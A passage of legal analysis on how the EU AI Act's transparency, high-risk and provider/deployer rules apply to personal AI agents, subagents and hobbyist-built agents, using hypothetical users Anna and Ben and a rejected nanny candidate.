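The exclusion for calls between machines belongs to Article 50(1). Article 50(2) does not mention direct interaction, so a subagent company cannot assume that text it sends to another agent needs no mark. Its best argument for leaving such text unmarked is that a mark would not serve the duty's purpose. The European Commission says the duty benefits people likely to be exposed to the content and those who help keep information trustworthy, such as researchers and the media. Marking a short message that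 one agent sends to another and then deletes would help none of them. The argument does not cover a written assessment of each nanny, because Anna will read it.

If the recruitment subagent writes the assessments and Anna's agent shortens them, the subagent company and the platform both provide systems that generate text. The platform should mark the shortened version as its own agent's output, since the rewriting may have removed the subagent's mark. The underlying model's provider has no duty under Article 50 unless it also provides such a system, but the Commission encourages model providers to build in marking, which would make marking easier for both companies.

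### The insurer's agent

The high-risk rules may also apply to the life insurance quote. Point 5(c) of Annex III covers AI systems intended for risk assessment and pricing of life and health insurance for individuals. The Annex III part of the European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines includes every step that leads to a policy or a refusal, so a quote can fall within the rules even if Anna never buys the insurance. One example is a system that uses an applicant's age, health, family history, habits and occupation to help decide whether to insure her and on what conditions.

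The result would differ if Anna wanted car or home insurance, because point 5(c) does not cover either. It also does not cover systems that only handle claims or help design insurance products.

Some insurers may use their agent only to collect answers, while separate software calculates the price. If that software is also an AI system, the insurer cannot avoid the rules by keeping the two apart, since the Commission would assess them together. If the software only looks up a price in a fixed table, it may not be an AI system. The agent would then resemble one of the Commission's examples from consumer credit, a system that helps applicants complete a form but takes no part in the assessment. The Commission places that system outside the high-risk rules for credit.

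If the insurer's agent is high-risk, the insurer will have a deployer's duties under Article 26 from 2 December 2027. It will also have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, because Article 27 requires this of anyone who deploys a system covered by point 5(c). If the insurer developed the agent itself, it will have a provider's duties as well.

Article 26(11) will also require the insurer to tell Anna about the system. If the insurer attaches this notice to the quote, her agent might reduce three pages to a monthly price and leave the notice out. A notice that reaches only her agent may not count as informing her, so the insurer would be safer if it also wrote to Anna directly or showed her the notice before she signed.

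### The recruitment subagent

The recruitment subagent is an easier case. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers AI systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications and evaluate candidates. The European Commission counts ranking candidates as covered, and requires only that the system appreciably influence the decision. The subagent is therefore still high-risk even though Anna reads the list and chooses whom to interview.

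The Commission gives the example of an online platform that ranks self-employed people for consumers who need help with various tasks, and classifies its ranking system as high-risk because the ranking affects people's access to work. If the rules cover a system that helps a consumer find a self-employed gardener, they should also cover one that helps her hire a nanny. The company could argue that the rules are meant for business recruitment, because the Commission refers to the imbalance of power between recruiters and candidates, and a parent looking for a nanny has less power than a large employer. The Commission's example weakens that argument because the platform's users are also consumers.

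Article 6(3) offers the company little help. It exempts some systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks. The Commission accepts the exemption for tools that arrange interviews or check a professional qualification against a register, but not for tools that score or rank people. The exemption is also unavailable to systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or likely performance at work. A subagent that predicts which candidate will be a good nanny almost certainly does this.

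From December 2027, the subagent company will therefore have to manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that it records events and humans can oversee it. The company will also have to give deployers instructions for use. Before supplying the system, it will have to assess whether the system complies and register it in an EU database. For recruitment and insurance systems, the company can do this assessment itself.

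These duties protect the candidates even when the caller is a private individual. The company must examine its data for bias whether the applications come from a supermarket or from Anna's agent. It must also make human oversight possible, for instance by showing the reasons for a score, although Anna has no duty to read them. If the company sells finished shortlists, it is also the deployer and will itself have to tell the candidates about the system.

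The company should not expect another delay. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the legislators chose fixed dates that do not depend on when technical standards are published. Until those dates, the company has no duties under the high-risk rules, but data protection and discrimination law already apply to the ranking.

### Whether the personal agent is high-risk too

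Anna can use the platform's agent to recruit, although it is not a recruitment product. According to DLA Piper (2026), companies regularly ask whether tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot are automatically high-risk because people can use them for purposes listed in Annex III.

The platform's obligations depend on the intended purpose of its system. In the general-principles part of its draft, the European Commission treats high-risk uses as intended if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A platform that advertises an agent that "handles anything in your life" could therefore be the provider of a high-risk system, even if it never mentions a high-risk use such as recruitment.

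This goes too far if the provider's silence alone is enough. The Act's definition of intended purpose depends on what the provider specifies, not on what it could foresee. Article 25(1)(c) also covers general-purpose AI systems that are not high-risk until someone changes their purpose. It would cover much less if every broadly advertised system were high-risk from the start.

The Commission's concern is still valid, because a provider could otherwise sell an agent that ranks job applicants very well and avoid the rules by never mentioning that use. A court could address this by looking at the provider's whole presentation of the agent. If the platform's website shows a father using it to compare babysitters, recruitment is one of its intended purposes. But the agent's ability to rank nannies should not be enough to make recruitment an intended purpose when the site deals only with travel,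 shopping and calendars.

A clause in the terms of service will not protect a platform whose advertising contradicts it. The Commission expects limits on use to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials. A platform that forbids recruitment in its terms but has a "Find a nanny" button in its app has not excluded recruitment. The exclusion would be much more convincing if the agent declined to rank applicants and explained why. The draft does not expressly require such a block, but an authority would find it hard to argue that the platform intended a use that the product blocks.

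The draft could also still change. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a summary page on the AI Act Service Desk, gave 23 July 2026 as the deadline for comments, and the Commission appears not to have adopted a final version by December. For now, a platform has to plan its product for either reading.

The table below lists the companies' main duties in Anna's three tasks. It assumes that the high-risk rules cover the systems and that none of them is exempt as an older system under Article 111(2).

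| Task | Company | Duties that already apply | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a table | Agent platform | Disclose the AI to Anna and the restaurant's staff; mark generated content | None arising from the booking itself |
| Getting a life insurance quote | Agent platform | Disclose the AI to Anna; mark generated content | None arising from the quote itself |
| Getting a life insurance quote | Insurer | As provider, disclose the AI if people may also use it, and mark generated content | Deployer's duties, including the impact assessment and notice to Anna; provider's duties if it developed the agent |
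| Ranking nannies | Subagent company | Disclose the AI to any candidates it contacts; mark generated content | Provider's duties for a high-risk system; deployer's duties if it sells finished shortlists |
| Ranking nannies | Agent platform | Disclose the AI to Anna and any candidates it contacts; mark generated content | Provider's duties if recruitment is among the agent's intended purposes |

### Combinations assembled while a task runs

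Anna's agent could also rank the nannies without a recruitment subagent. It might send the applications to one subagent that extracts each person's work history, another that checks childcare qualifications against an official register, and a general text-comparison tool that scores each application against Anna's wishes. Anna would receive a ranked list, even though none of the three companies that provide these subagents has built a recruitment system that ranks people.

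Paragraph 75 of the Annex III part of the European Commission's draft covers such cases. If several AI systems form part of a more complex one and together materially influence a decision about an individual, the draft treats the combination as a single system for classification. The same applies to agents that work through linked actions, as long as those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. The law firm Freshfields also reads the draft to mean that companies cannot avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a system into parts.

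The rule works well when one company designs the split. A recruitment firm that divided its ranking tool into four harmless-looking modules would have chosen how they fit together and could assess the whole tool before selling it. But Anna's agent put together its own combination, used it for a few minutes and may never use it again. The Commission also expects providers to assess a system before they supply it, and nobody could have done that for this combination.

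Paragraph 75 determines whether the combination is high-risk, but not who its provider is. The platform is the strongest candidate because it developed the agent that assembles such combinations, and Anna sees the result under its name. It could not have tested every combination, but it could have decided which kinds of task the agent may take on and tested those. If its presentation of the agent covers recruitment, the ability to combine subagents for that purpose is part of the product it supplies. The platform should then be the provider of the whole combination, even though it did not choose each part.

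The platform knows nothing about the quality of a subagent that its software found five seconds earlier. That is a reason to restrict the subagents that the agent may use for recruitment. The platform would raise its lack of knowledge as an objection, but a company that supplies an ordinary AI system cannot excuse a faulty component by saying that it never examined it.

The platform has a much better defence if it has genuinely excluded recruitment. The combination then serves no purpose the platform intended, and Anna has used the agent outside its limits. The next section covers whether this could make her the provider.

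The subagent companies have a weaker connection to the combined system. The company that checks qualifications receives a name and a registration number and replies "confirmed" or "not confirmed". It does not see the other applications or know how Anna's agent will use the answer. It did not develop the combined system or supply it under its own name, so it should not count as its provider.

The subagent company can be less sure that its own part is exempt. The Commission gives a qualification check as an example of a narrow task that Article 6(3) exempts. But under paragraph 90 of the draft, a system loses that exemption if it is part of a complex system whose joint outputs materially influence a decision in a high-risk field, and the Commission specifically mentions agents. Taken literally, this means the same check would be exempt when a personnel officer uses it but high-risk when Anna's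 agent does. When the company put the check on the market, it could not know which would apply.

Paragraph 90 should therefore apply only to combinations that the component's provider intended. A company that advertises its qualification check as a module for agents that rank applicants has chosen to contribute to the ranking, unlike a company that offers the check to anyone who needs to verify a qualification. The draft permits this reading, because paragraph 75 refers to components that are configured for use in an Annex III field.

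The company behind the text-comparison tool could face a different problem, since someone else has turned its general product into a way to rank candidates. Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The platform takes on those duties if it configured its agent to use the tool for recruitment. If the agent's software chose the tool under general rules, it is doubtful whether the platform "modified" the tool's purpose. Under Article 25(2), the tool's original provider must give a new provider information and technical help, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

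The platform also becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, under Article 25(1)(a) if it puts its own name on the recruitment company's high-risk subagent and presents it as "our hiring assistant". The two companies may divide those duties differently by contract.

### Supply agreements

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk AI system and any third party that supplies an AI system, tool, service, component or process for use in it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The paragraph exempts third parties that make tools or components, other than general-purpose AI models, publicly available under a free and open-source licence.

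If the platform's agent is high-risk and uses the recruitment subagent, the platform needs such an agreement with the subagent company. The platform might ask for test results for different groups of applicants, notice of changes to the ranking method, and access to records when a candidate complains. It would need these to show that its own system complies.

If only the subagent is high-risk, Article 25(4) requires the subagent company to have an agreement with whoever supplies its language model or the tool that reads CVs. It does not need one with the platform, which calls on the subagent but supplies nothing for use in it. The article also does not require an agreement between the platform and the insurer, because the insurer's agent belongs to the other side of the transaction and is not part of Anna's agent.

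The requirement is difficult to meet when an agent finds a subagent during a task, because the two companies may never have heard of each other. Anna's agent could accept the subagent company's standard terms electronically, and a court might treat that as a written agreement. But standard terms that only set a price and limit liability would not give the platform the information and access it needs. The subagent company could publish fuller terms for all callers, perhaps based on any voluntary model terms the AI Office recommends under Article 25(4).

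A platform whose agent is high-risk would be safer allowing only subagents from companies it already has an agreement with, at least for tasks such as recruitment. The agent would be less flexible, but the platform would know which systems it was combining and could test them beforehand.

Article 25 will apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027, so the platform does not yet need these agreements, but negotiating them may take some time. A subagent company with hundreds of callers will not want to show each of them its ranking method, and Article 25(5) protects trade secrets. The parties will have to agree on how much the platform can learn about the subagent without receiving the method.

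## When a private individual becomes a provider

The personal exemption removes only the duties of deployers. A private individual who is the provider of an AI system has a provider's duties, even if the system is used only for personal purposes.

Anna has little reason to worry about this while she uses the platform's agent without modifying it. Ben, a hypothetical friend of hers, has more reason to worry because he has built an agent at home for his own use. It runs on his laptop, uses a language model that he rents by the month, and reads and writes his email with free software from the internet. It also uses two paid subagents, one that finds flights and one that compares energy contracts. Ben wrote the code that connects these parts.

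The definition of provider in Article 3(3) expressly includes natural persons and, unlike the definition of deployer, has no exception for personal activities. Ben is a provider if he developed an AI system, or had one developed, and then placed it on the market or put it into service under his own name or trademark.

### Whether assembling an agent is developing one

The Act does not define "develop", but Ben has probably developed an AI system, because no agent that could read his email and book his flights existed until he connected the parts. He could argue that other people did the difficult work, since he trained no model and wrote perhaps 200 lines of code. But the Act treats the model and the system separately. Mishcon de Reya's copy defines a "downstream provider" as someone who provides an AI system that integrates a model, even if the model comes from someone else, so a person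 can develop a system without developing the model inside it.

The two subagents do not become his. He pays for them as finished products, and the companies that supply them remain their providers.

Many people set up an agent without developing one. The European Commission describes customers as using an AI application directly when they integrate it into their existing processes without modifications or additional components. If Anna gives her agent access to her calendar and tells it to keep its answers short, she is still using the platform's product. The same should apply if she saves a page of instructions under the name "my travel agent", because the platform designed the product to accept such instructions.

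Ben might also ask a coding agent to write the whole program and never read a line of it. That would not take him outside the definition of provider, which covers anyone who has a system developed. It should not matter that software did the programming, since Ben would be the only person who decided to create this particular agent.

### Whether own use is putting into service

Ben has not offered his agent to anyone, so he has not placed it on the market. However, he may have put it into service when he began to use it. Putting a system into service means supplying it "for first use directly to the deployer or for own use" in the EU, for its intended purpose.

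The wording suggests that he did. The definition refers to own use and does not mention a commercial activity. The preceding definition, of making available on the market, does mention one, so the omission was probably deliberate. "Own use" is also an alternative to supplying a deployer, so it does not matter whether Ben counts as a deployer under Article 3(4).

This reading also protects other people. Suppose Ben's agent exchanges emails with a plumber about a leaking boiler. If Ben is the provider, Article 50(1) requires him to design the agent so that the plumber learns he is dealing with an AI. Otherwise, probably nobody has that duty, because the company behind the language model did not build the agent.

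The words "for own use" show that a person can "supply" something to himself, even if Ben objects that this is impossible. Ben would find some support in the European Commission's example of own use, which concerns "a company or another organisation", such as a public authority that develops a chatbot in-house. However, the Commission does not say that private individuals can never put a system into service.

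A more technical objection is that Ben's agent has no intended purpose, because he has written no instructions for use, advertising or technical documentation that would show one. But accepting this argument would mean that a company could avoid the rules for its in-house tools by documenting nothing. A court could also treat the written instructions Ben gave his agent as a sufficient record of its purpose.

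His best objection is that using his agent to rank nannies for his own children could make him the provider of a high-risk system in December 2027. He would then have the same duties as the recruitment subagent company, from risk management to registration in the EU database. Anna would have no such duties if she used a commercial recruitment subagent for the same search. Legislators who freed private individuals from keeping logs are unlikely to have wanted them to take on all these duties for a program on a laptop.

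The wording still favours treating Ben as someone who puts a system into service. Article 2(10) removes only the obligations of deployers, so a court that wanted to exempt Ben from the obligations of providers would need another basis in the text.

### "Under its own name or trademark"

The best basis for deciding whether a private individual is a provider may be the requirement that a provider act under its own name or trademark. This is simple to apply to a company that sells a product, because the name is on the website or the box. It is harder to apply to Ben, whose agent has no packaging and may have a name that only he knows.

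On one reading, the phrase requires a name that other people can see. A name or trademark usually shows customers who is responsible for a product, and someone who builds a tool only for their own use has no customers. Ben would then not be a provider, even though he developed the agent and put it into service.

On the other reading, a person acts under their own name if they act on their own account and do not pass on someone else's product. Ben meets that test, because no other person or company presents the finished agent as theirs. This reading works better when applied to organisations, because otherwise an employer that built a tool for its own use to rank job applicants could escape a provider's duties by leaving the tool nameless.

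The agent's emails do not show whether Ben is its provider. If they begin "I am an AI system writing for Ben", they name him as the person the agent acts for, as the European Commission expects of every agent, but do not present him as its developer. Anna's agent would name her in the same way, and she is plainly not its provider.

The second reading is more convincing, because the definition gives no reason to interpret the same words differently for companies and individuals. On the text alone, Ben is probably a provider, though less clearly than a company would be. A court could still limit "own use" to professional activities, in line with the purpose of the personal exemption. That would be sensible for the high-risk duties but less so for Article 50(1), because the plumber has the same interest in knowing that they are dealing with an AI, whoever built the agent.

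Until a court decides, Ben can deal with most of the risk by having his agent say at the top of each email that it is an AI. The marking duty in Article 50(2) is harder for a hobbyist to meet, because he is unlikely to invent a reliable way to mark text. His practical option is to choose a model whose developer has built in marking, and to leave that marking in place.

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system reaches the market or enters service, so Ben can test his agent by having it write to a second email account of his own without taking on these duties. But the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a trial message to an actual plumber may fall outside it. A separate exclusion for scientific research applies only if research is the system's sole purpose, so Ben cannot rely on it once the agent also books his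 dentist appointments, even if he calls the project an experiment.

### Giving the agent to friends

Suppose Ben gives copies of his agent to five friends and asks for nothing in return. He does not place it on the market, because that requires commercial activity. If he were a freelance programmer who gave the agent away to attract clients, he would probably be acting commercially.

Ben may still put the agent into service, because he supplies it for first use directly to the people who will use it. But the definition requires the recipient to be a deployer, which produces a strange result if private users are never deployers. One friend uses the agent to plan holidays, so on that reading Ben has not put her copy into service. Another is a self-employed translator who uses it to answer clients, so Ben has put that copy into service and is its provider. He gave them both the same file on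 the same evening and may not know what either does with it.

Treating private users as deployers in this definition avoids that result but makes Ben the provider of all five copies. This is a heavier burden for someone doing a favour, but it is defensible for the transparency duties, because his friends did not design the agent and the people it contacts have nobody else to rely on. The name requirement is also easier to meet here, because if Ben hands the agent over as his own work, he presents it to others under his name in the ordinary sense.

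A friend who forwards the agent to her brother is not a provider, because she did not develop it. She is not a distributor either, because a distributor makes a system available on the market, which requires commercial activity.

### Publishing the agent online

Ben might instead put the agent on a public website for anyone to download. If he earns nothing from it and does not use it to promote a business, he has not placed it on the market. Sharing it would be much more likely to count as a commercial activity if he added advertisements, a paid version or a support contract.

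Whether an individual who publishes an agent also puts it into service depends on the word "directly" in the definition. The better reading is that putting into service requires supply to a particular user, so non-commercial publication does not meet the definition. "Directly" could instead mean only that there is no dealer between supplier and user, and then every download would count. But offering a product to the public is normally covered by placing on the market, which the legislators limited to commercial activities. That limit would mean little for software if every free download also put a system into service.

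It is awkward that Ben becomes a provider when he gives his agent to five friends but not when he offers it to 50,000 strangers. One possible justification is that his friends receive a working agent from someone they trust, while the strangers download code and decide for themselves whether to run it. That does not protect the people whom the strangers' agents contact, and a court that gave more weight to protecting them could decide that the downloads also make Ben a provider.

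### The open-source exclusion

Programmers who publish software free of charge often use an open-source licence. Article 2(12) excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the whole Act, unless someone places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems or as systems that fall under Article 5 or Article 50. The European Commission refers to recital 102, which describes such a licence as one that lets people share the software openly and access, use, modify and redistribute it freely.

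The exclusion applies only to systems that have been released. If Ben keeps his agent on his laptop, he has not released it under any licence, even if he built it entirely from open-source components.

Even an agent released as open source rarely qualifies for the exclusion, because almost every personal agent interacts with people or generates text and so falls under Article 50. A program that only sorts family photos into folders could qualify, but an agent that answers email could not. The Commission confirms in paragraph 23 of its July 2026 guidelines that open-source systems within the scope of Article 50 remain subject to the transparency duties.

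Paragraph 24 is more useful to hobbyists. The Commission does not apply Article 50 to those who provide free and open-source components, such as models, data or tools, if the components are not themselves AI systems "in part or in whole". If Ben publishes only the small tool that lets his agent read a calendar, he has no transparency duties for it.

The limit for high-risk systems could affect volunteers more than companies if the European Commission keeps its draft rule on broadly presented systems. A volunteer may describe an agent in two sentences without thinking to exclude high-risk uses such as recruitment, whereas a company has lawyers to write those exclusions into its documents. This is another reason not to infer that a use is part of a system's intended purpose just because the provider didn't exclude it.

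### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an example of an agent that people run themselves. Its GitHub page describes it as "Your own personal AI assistant" and offers the code under the MIT licence. The licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the software, so it fits the description in recital 102. According to the project description on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and software, OpenClaw runs on the user's own devices and connects to services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can check inboxes, coordinate calendars and run coding agents.

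The assistant converses with its user through chat services and produces text, which brings it within Article 50, so the open-source exclusion probably does not cover it. Whether the people behind the project are its provider is a separate question that depends partly on whether they release it in the course of a commercial activity. An open-source licence does not show that a release is non-commercial, since companies use such licences too.

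The OpenClaw project could argue that it supplies only a component. An August 2026 copy of its read-me file describes a program that connects models and tools. Without a model, such a program cannot interpret a message or plan a task. On that argument, an AI system exists only once a user adds a model, and the user is the one who develops it.

This would make thousands of private individuals developers just for following a set-up guide. It also fits poorly with the Commission's words "in part or in whole", since the program is at least a large part of the finished agent, even if it is supplied without everything it needs to run. The better view is that the project develops the assistant and a person who installs it unchanged only uses it. That person is a deployer at most, and the exemption applies if the use is purely personal.

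The licence also allows users to change the program. The European Commission gives the example of a company that modifies another provider's generative system, for instance with new training data, puts it into service under its own name, and so becomes the provider of the new system. Ben would be in a similar position if he rewrote how OpenClaw plans its tasks and gave the result to friends under a new name. Adding a ready-made extension should not make him a provider.

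A small change to an agent can matter more than a large one. Suppose a version of the assistant tells strangers that it is an AI, and Ben deletes the few lines of code that do so. The original provider has met its duty, and Ben has hardly developed a new agent, so neither may be responsible for the missing disclosure. A court could treat Ben as the provider of the altered version because he designed it to lack the feature that Article 50(1) requires. But the definition of provider would be difficult to apply because he would still be using the agent under OpenClaw's name.

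### Whether Anna becomes a provider by ranking nannies

Article 25(1)(c) could make Anna a provider even though she has built nothing. It applies to any distributor, importer, "deployer or other third-party" who changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk.

Suppose Anna gives six applications to her general agent, which has no recruitment subagent, and asks it to rank the candidates. If the platform presents its agent as suitable for hiring, Article 25(1)(c) does not apply, because the agent was high-risk from the start and the platform is its provider. The Commission's broad approach to intended purpose therefore protects Anna as well as the candidates. She is most at risk of becoming a provider if the platform has clearly excluded recruitment.

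Read literally, the rule could then cover her. If private users are deployers whose duties Article 2(10) removes, she belongs to a group that Article 25 names. If they are not deployers, she could be an "other third-party", a term the Act does not define. Article 2(10) would not help her in either case, because it removes a deployer's duties and she would have a provider's. The recital behind the rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25*, repeats the wording about modifying the intended purpose and makes no exception for private users.

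The context supports a narrower reading of "third-party". The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page, *Article 25*, gives the article's title as "Responsibilities along the AI value chain". The Brussels think tank paper *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (CERRE, 2026) likewise refers to "other third parties active in the AI value chain". On this reading, the term would naturally include a consultant who adapts an agent for clients, but not a parent who uses one at home. The argument has limited weight because CERRE does not discuss private users in that passage, and deployers are also at the end of the chain.

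It is also doubtful that Anna modifies the agent's intended purpose. If every use outside the intended purpose changed that purpose, anyone who misused an ordinary system in a high-risk field would become its provider. Anna has asked the agent to do something the platform did not intend, but she has not altered the agent or what the platform tells people about it.

Taken strictly, this argument would leave Article 25(1)(c) with no effect, because only the provider writes the documents that determine the intended purpose, so nobody else could ever modify it. The provision must at least cover a business that sets up a general agent to screen every application it receives, because that business has given the agent a new, lasting purpose. Asking an agent to rank six nannies on one evening is different because it doesn't give the agent a lasting purpose. Some cases will fall in between, and CERRE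 notes that the intended purpose of agentic systems can be harder to discern than that of other systems.

The consequences of treating Anna as a provider are the best reason not to do so. She could not carry out a provider's duties, because she cannot see how the agent works. Under Article 25(2), the original provider would also stop being the provider of that specific system, although it would normally have to help her. The candidates would then be relying on a parent who cannot test the system instead of a company that can.

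Under the literal reading, Anna would also be worse off for using a less specialised tool. If she used a commercial recruitment subagent, and hiring a nanny is a personal activity, she would have no duties because of the exemption. Similarly, an autistic person could use a purpose-built emotion recognition system without any duties, but might become a provider by asking a general agent to interpret a friend's tone of voice.

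Supporters of the literal reading could answer that someone has to protect the candidates when the platform has excluded recruitment. That is a serious concern, but giving Anna duties she cannot perform would not protect them. A court should therefore hold that a private individual who only uses a general agent for a personal task does not become a provider under Article 25(1)(c). The words "third-party" and "modify" can be read to allow this, so the court would not have to invent an exception. The Commission could include such a case in its planned guidelines on Article 25.

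Article 25(1)(b) is harder to avoid. It covers anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, including by making changes that the provider did not plan for and that affect the system's compliance. Suppose the owner of emotion recognition glasses disables the warning that appears when a reading is unreliable. He has altered the system itself, so he cannot argue that he only used it differently. He could still argue that someone who changes a device only for himself is not part of the value chain.

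Anna's position would also change if she supplied her customised agent to other people. Suppose she writes detailed scoring rules for nannies, sets up the general agent to apply them and shares that agent with 30 parents at her children's school. She has then given the agent a lasting purpose in a high-risk field and passed it on to others. Even if she charges nothing, Article 25(1)(c) could reasonably apply to her.

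## Whether the missing duties pass to anyone else

If Anna is neither a provider nor a deployer with duties, the nanny candidates have less protection than they would if a business were hiring. That does not necessarily mean the recruitment subagent company or the agent platform must take over the duties Anna does not have, even though both helped produce the ranking and may earn money from it.

### The argument for a transfer

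That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. The legislators wanted every risky use of an AI system to have a user who is responsible for it.
2. A private individual under the personal exemption cannot be that user.
3. The nearest business must therefore take the individual's place.

Under this argument, a company would have a deployer's duties without meeting the definition of a deployer. This differs from the claim that a platform is a deployer because it controls the agent.

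The first premise has some support in the Act's aims, which include a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Recital 13 does not clearly support it. The recital restates the exclusion for personal use and adds that the use of a system "may affect persons other than the deployer", which suggests that the legislators knew about the effects on other people when they exempted private users. A recital also cannot create a duty that is missing from the articles.

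The Act leaves other risky uses without a responsible user. It does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. Under Article 111(2), a supermarket that recruits with an older, unchanged system may have none of the duties for high-risk systems, although its applicants face the same risks as any other employer's.

The second premise is true only of the deployer's duties under the AI Act, because Anna may still be responsible to the candidates under other laws. It also does not show that the deployer's role is vacant. Under Article 2(10), Anna is a deployer, but the Act does not apply to her obligations, so she has none to pass on and nobody needs to replace her. The role is vacant only on a literal reading of Article 3(4), and neither provision names a substitute.

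The third premise is the weakest. Article 25 shows that the legislators knew how to transfer duties, but it transfers only the duties of providers, and only in listed cases. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, interpret one of those cases broadly. They argue that a deployer who uses a general agent for a high-risk purpose, such as a physician who uses a general chatbot for diagnosis, generally becomes the provider of a high-risk system. On that reading, duties move from the company that built the agent towards the user, which is the opposite of what the transfer argument needs.

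It is also unclear which business would be nearest. The subagent company ranked the candidates, the platform showed Anna the ranking, and a third company may have supplied the language model. None of them could tell from the Act whether it had to inform the candidates.

That uncertainty matters because breaches can lead to fines. The Court of Justice held in *Könecke* (1984) that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. Article 99(4) of the AI Act lists, by role, the duties whose breach can lead to a fine. It includes deployers who breach Article 26, but not companies whose customers are exempt from that article. An authority that fined the platform for failing to notify a candidate could not cite any provision that required the platform to do so.

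### The principle of effectiveness

Supporters of a transfer could reply that EU law must be effective, and that a court should reject a reading that leaves the candidates without protection. Their best precedent is *SCHUFA*, a data protection case the Court decided in December 2023. A lender refused someone a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA for information, but the agency disclosed only limited details and argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

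The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court held that SCHUFA itself made such a decision by calculating the score, provided that the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in protection, because the lender generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and so could not explain it. The recruitment subagent company is in a similar position to SCHUFA, since it knows how the ranking works while Anna sees only a list.

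However, the Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to cover what SCHUFA did; it did not transfer the lender's duties to SCHUFA. The AI Act leaves less room for such a broad interpretation, because the right to an explanation in Article 86 concerns a decision that the deployer takes on the basis of a system's output, which treats the output and the decision as separate. The lender in *SCHUFA* also had no exemption comparable to Anna's.

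The exemption is meant to keep private life free of duties designed for organisations. If a platform had to perform a deployer's duties for Anna, it would need to supervise how she chose a nanny, keep records of her search and perhaps stop her from using the list. This would protect the candidates, but it would also let a company supervise a family's private decisions.

A court can still use the principle of effectiveness where the Act's wording allows more than one reading. It could hold that a company selling finished shortlists uses its own AI system, or that a platform's advertising makes recruitment one of its agent's intended purposes. Either company would then have duties because it met the definition of a deployer or provider.

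### Duties the companies already have

As providers, the companies already have some of the duties that people might want to transfer to them, such as examining data for bias. The exemption does not affect those duties. The duties that disappear when Anna takes the supermarket's place are those of a deployer, such as telling applicants about the high-risk system.

Private customers can nevertheless change what a provider has to do in practice. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks, taking into account the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer. A company that sells a ranking tool to supermarkets may assume that a trained recruiter will check the results. If it also sells the tool to families, it should expect some parents to accept the first name on the list. The company might therefore have to explain the rankings more plainly,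 warn against relying on small differences in score, or prevent the tool from ranking candidates when it has too little information.

This is the best way to protect the candidates under the existing Act because it relies on a duty the company clearly has. However, Gardhouse and colleagues point out that Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The provider can't ensure that Anna checks a ranking, even if it makes the ranking easier to check.

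### What a rejected candidate loses

Suppose Clara, a nanny, applies to Anna and comes fifth out of six. Anna interviews only the first two. Assume this happens in 2028, that the hiring is purely personal, that the high-risk rules cover the subagent and that Anna is its only user. The subagent company supplies an AI system and does not sell finished shortlists.

The table compares what Clara would receive if a supermarket used the same subagent to rank her and what the subagent company must do whoever the user is. Anna has none of these duties.

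| Protection | What a supermarket would have to do | What the subagent company must do in either case |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell Clara that it uses a high-risk system to help make the decision | Disclose the AI only if the subagent interacts with her directly |
| Human oversight | Give the task to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority | Design the system so that people can oversee it |
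| Logging | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Build in automatic logging and keep the logs under its own control for at least six months |
| Explanation | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision if Clara asks and Article 86 applies | Give the user instructions and information, but nothing to Clara |

The loss of the notice is the most serious, because Clara cannot question a ranking she does not know about. The disclosure duty in Article 50(1) is a poor substitute, since the subagent may never contact her. Hacker and Holweg think no disclosure is necessary even if it emails her a question, because they do not consider receiving an agent's email a direct interaction with the system. The Commission's later guidelines take a broader view of written contact, so a careful company would disclose the AI anyway.

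How much the loss of human oversight matters depends on how well the supermarket would have carried it out. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act states the deployer's oversight duty in fairly general terms and requires little more than competent staff. A hurried manager might also interview only the first two people on the list. But the supermarket would at least have to give someone the authority to disagree with the ranking, and an inspector could check whether it had done so.

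The provider's own obligations cover logging better than the other missing duties. The subagent runs on its company's servers, so the company probably controls the logs and has to keep them. An authority investigating the system could then find out how it ranked Clara. The AI Act gives her no right to see the logs, but data protection law may if they contain her personal data.

The company must also monitor how its system performs after it reaches the market, report serious incidents and correct the system if it does not comply. Through this monitoring, the company could discover that the subagent regularly gives low scores to women who have taken a career break. It would probably not learn of an isolated mistake in Clara's ranking, because Anna has no duty to report it.

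#### The right to an explanation

The loss of an explanation is harder to analyse because Article 86 is worded as a right of the affected person. Clara could argue that Article 2(10) removes only deployers' obligations, not her rights. On that view, Anna is still a deployer and must still explain her decision.

The argument is probably wrong. Clara's right is to an explanation from the deployer, so it cannot exist without a matching obligation on Anna. If the exemption left such obligations in place whenever the Act worded them as someone else's rights, its scope would depend on how legislators worded each article. On the literal reading of Article 3(4), Clara's argument fails at an earlier step, because there is no deployer.

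The candidate cannot demand the explanation from the subagent company either, unless that company is also a deployer that took the decision. Even without the exemption, a full explanation would need information from both the company and Anna. The company could explain why the candidate came fifth but might not know why Anna interviewed two people instead of five, and Anna could not explain how the system scored them.

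#### How much the gap matters

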